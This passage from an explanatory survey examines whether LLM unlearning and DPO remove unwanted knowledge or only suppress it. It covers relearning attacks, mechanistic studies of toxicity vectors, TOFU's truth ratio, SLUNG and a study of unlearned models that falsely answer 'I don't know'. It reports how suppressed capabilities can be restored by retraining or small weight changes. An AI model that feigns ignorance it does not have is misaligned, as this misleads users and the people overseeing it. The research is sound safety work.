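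Retraining on unrelated data partly solves this, since such data can't teach the pattern. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that this retraining almost completely restored performance on the forgotten material for both RMU and the method of Yao and colleagues. The speed of retraining can also help show whether a pattern was removed. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the first few tokens changed most. So few steps are unlikely to have taught the model how to write the answers, and more probably undid a shallow suppression of them.

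More recent methods do better, though not consistently. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and reports markedly lower accuracy after retraining on questions about cybersecurity. Before retraining, BLADE (2026) scored 0.97 on the easiest TOFU task, compared with 0.64 for NPO, on a measure that combines a judge model's ratings of forgetting and of the quality of other answers. But the paper reports that BLADE does worse when the model is trained on the forgotten material again. Since that material can reteach the facts, some of the drop may come from relearning rather than from facts that had only been suppressed.

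### What changes inside the model

Another approach is to look for what produces the pattern and check whether it is still in the model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did this for toxic language in GPT2-medium, an old model with 355 million parameters.

Each layer of such a model contains many fixed vectors. When the text so far activates one of them, the layer adds it to the hidden vector, which makes some tokens more probable and others less. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the model's hidden vectors. They then picked the 128 fixed vectors closest in direction to the probe's toxic direction. Many of these raised the probability of swear words or insults.

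DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The toxic vectors were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden vector, which kept it away from the region where they switch on.

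Suppose an active toxic vector adds 3 to the logit of a swear word, which has a probability of 0.3. If the vector's activation falls to a twentieth of its original value, it adds only 0.15. The word's probability then drops to about 0.02 and its loss rises by 2.5 nats, even though the vector itself has not changed.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic language without removing it. To check, they reversed the bypass with a small adjustment to the weights and no further training, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

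Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, challenge part of this account. In each original model, they set the activations of the toxic vectors to their values after DPO and changed nothing else. If the toxic vectors were the main cause, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. The change produced only 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT2-medium and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in between.

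Yang and colleagues found instead that DPO shifts activations slightly throughout the network. Afterwards, between 52% and 58% of the vectors contribute less to toxicity and the rest contribute more, but the net effect is a reduction. Some of that reduction comes from vectors that point away from toxicity and become more active. When the researchers copied the changes in all the groups of vectors that reduced toxicity, toxicity fell about as much as it did with DPO, or more.

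The dispute is only about where the suppression happens. Yang and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between these vectors before and after DPO in all four models. That figure alone doesn't show that the models kept their capacity for toxic language, since changes of the same size were enough to alter their behaviour. The better evidence is that Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour without training the model on it again, though they showed this only in GPT2-medium.

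*MetaSteer* (2026) simplifies further by approximating DPO as adding one fixed vector to the model's hidden state. It notes that the argument for this approximation is exact only at the position where two responses first differ, and that different pairs of tokens may require different directions.

If suppression leaves the internal features in place, training could target those features directly. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) attach a small classifier that predicts from each token's hidden vector whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. They train the language model so that the classifier can't distinguish the two, while keeping the language model's predictions on harmless text close to the reference model's. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced the toxicity score to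 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO and 0.151 for DPO. They also report that the reduction holds up better after retraining, whether on ten toxic examples or on 1,000 harmless ones.

An erased feature does not prove that the information has been removed. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes find little in the activations of models trained with RMU, even though retraining recovers most of the facts. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a probe can also fail because it was applied in the wrong place or was too simple to detect what was there.

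### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

The clearest standard for removal is a model that never trained on the unwanted material, such as the one that serves as the ideal result in TOFU. The benchmark compares the unlearned model with it through a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question, the ratio is

(average over several wrong answers of p(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / p(reworded right answer)^(1/length).

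The exponents turn whole-answer probabilities into per-token ones. Rewording the right answer keeps the score from depending on one exact wording. The made-up figures below show how the ratio behaves.

| Model | Per-token probability, right answer | Per-token probability, wrong answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the author | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Never trained on the author | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
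| Trained on the author, then penalised too much | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues used these ratios to calculate forget quality, which is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the two models' ratios by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

The third model in the table has the highest loss on the right answer, but the test would easily distinguish it from the second. If a model was never trained on text about an author, nothing would make it give true facts about that author a lower probability than false ones. A model that does this must contain information that distinguishes the true facts from the false ones, just as Roger's model had to memorise the passwords it avoided. A loss above the never-trained model's level is therefore a sign of the intervention.

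Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The 1% task has only 40 questions, so the cumulative distributions can differ by about 0.3 before the p-value falls below 0.05. The limit is about 0.1 for the 10% task, which has 400 questions. The truth ratio also measures only outputs under ordinary prompts, so a model that still held all the facts would pass if it suppressed the right answers to exactly the level of a model that never learned them.

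In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers unlearned 10% of a dataset, then used a tenth of the forgotten examples to fine-tune both the unlearned model and a model that had never been trained on them. They tracked how much of an answer they had to supply before each model could complete it. The never-trained model remained poor at this throughout, so the small sample had not taught it the other forgotten examples. A model unlearned with a version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole, instead of entry by entry, performed about the same. This is some of the better evidence for removal, and it shows that the result can depend on how the optimiser updates the weights as well as on the objective.

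For most rejected behaviour, nobody can make this comparison. Flattery, rudeness and careless reasoning occur throughout the text models learn from, so there is no list of documents to leave out.

### When suppression is the aim

Developers don't always want to remove the pattern. A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse, and one that advises people on fraud has to understand how fraud works. For such a model, unlearning succeeds if the loss on the unwanted text is high and the model still understands that text well.

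*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method designed to produce models that understand toxic text without generating it. SLUNG includes toxic text in the training data but doesn't train the model to predict the toxic tokens. One version ignores the loss on those tokens, and the other applies an unlikelihood penalty to them. The tokens remain in the model's context as it learns to predict the harmless text that follows, and predicting that text well requires some understanding of the toxic text before it.

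The researchers continued training OLMo 1B, whose earlier data had been filtered for toxicity, on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. They measured understanding by how well a linear probe could classify comments as toxic from the model's hidden vectors. Both versions of SLUNG did better on this than a model trained to predict all of the same text, and wrote much less toxic text. The original OLMo, which had seen very little toxic material, wrote the least of all but was also the worst at recognising it.

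The unlikelihood version had a higher perplexity on harmless Reddit text (17.9) than the version that ignored the loss (17.1), so the penalty seems to have also made the model less likely to predict the site's general style. In a separate experiment, SLUNG models could answer questions about invented entities while avoiding their names.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues treat toxic features that a probe can find as a weakness, whereas they are the goal of SLUNG, because the two groups want to prevent different things. A model that can recognise an insult does little harm if someone later gets it to write one, but detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon is more dangerous, especially if anyone can download the weights and retrain the model.

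Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing information, because making it hard enough to reach might be sufficient. They still aim for removal because they think researchers tend to overestimate how hard suppressed information is to reach. They recommend that anyone who proposes an unlearning method state whether it is meant to remove information or only make it hard to reach.

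### Models that say "I don't know"

Suppression also raises the question of what the model tells people who ask about the suppressed material. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology. They wanted a model that had lost the information to say so each time it was asked.

A model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain facts often did so, but it still did well on multiple-choice questions about them, so the training had hidden the facts rather than removed them. A developer who measured only the loss on the correct written answers might well have seen it rise as intended.

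Gradient ascent and NPO produced a different kind of false admission of ignorance. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, the models chose it very often, but they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". The NPO-trained model had been avoiding the first four positions, whatever they contained. Once the researchers shuffled the options, it chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

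The probabilities behind these choices also differ from those of a model that lacks the knowledge. Such a model should spread the probability for the first token over many candidates, but both methods produced models that put nearly all of it on a few, some of them rare or irrelevant.

RMU was better at removing the targeted answers without damaging other abilities, but the model then tended to invent replacements. To correct this, Gu and colleagues developed ReVa, which trains the model to reproduce, on the forgotten topics, the pattern of internal activity that occurs when it declines a question. The researchers asked each question and, if the model declined, asked a follow-up question.

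| Method | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to answer "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa made the answers more consistent, but consistency doesn't show that the information was removed, and Gu and colleagues did not study retraining in any depth. If a model still contains the information, "I don't know" is false no matter how often the model repeats it, whereas "I can't help with that" would be true whether training had removed the information or only suppressed it.
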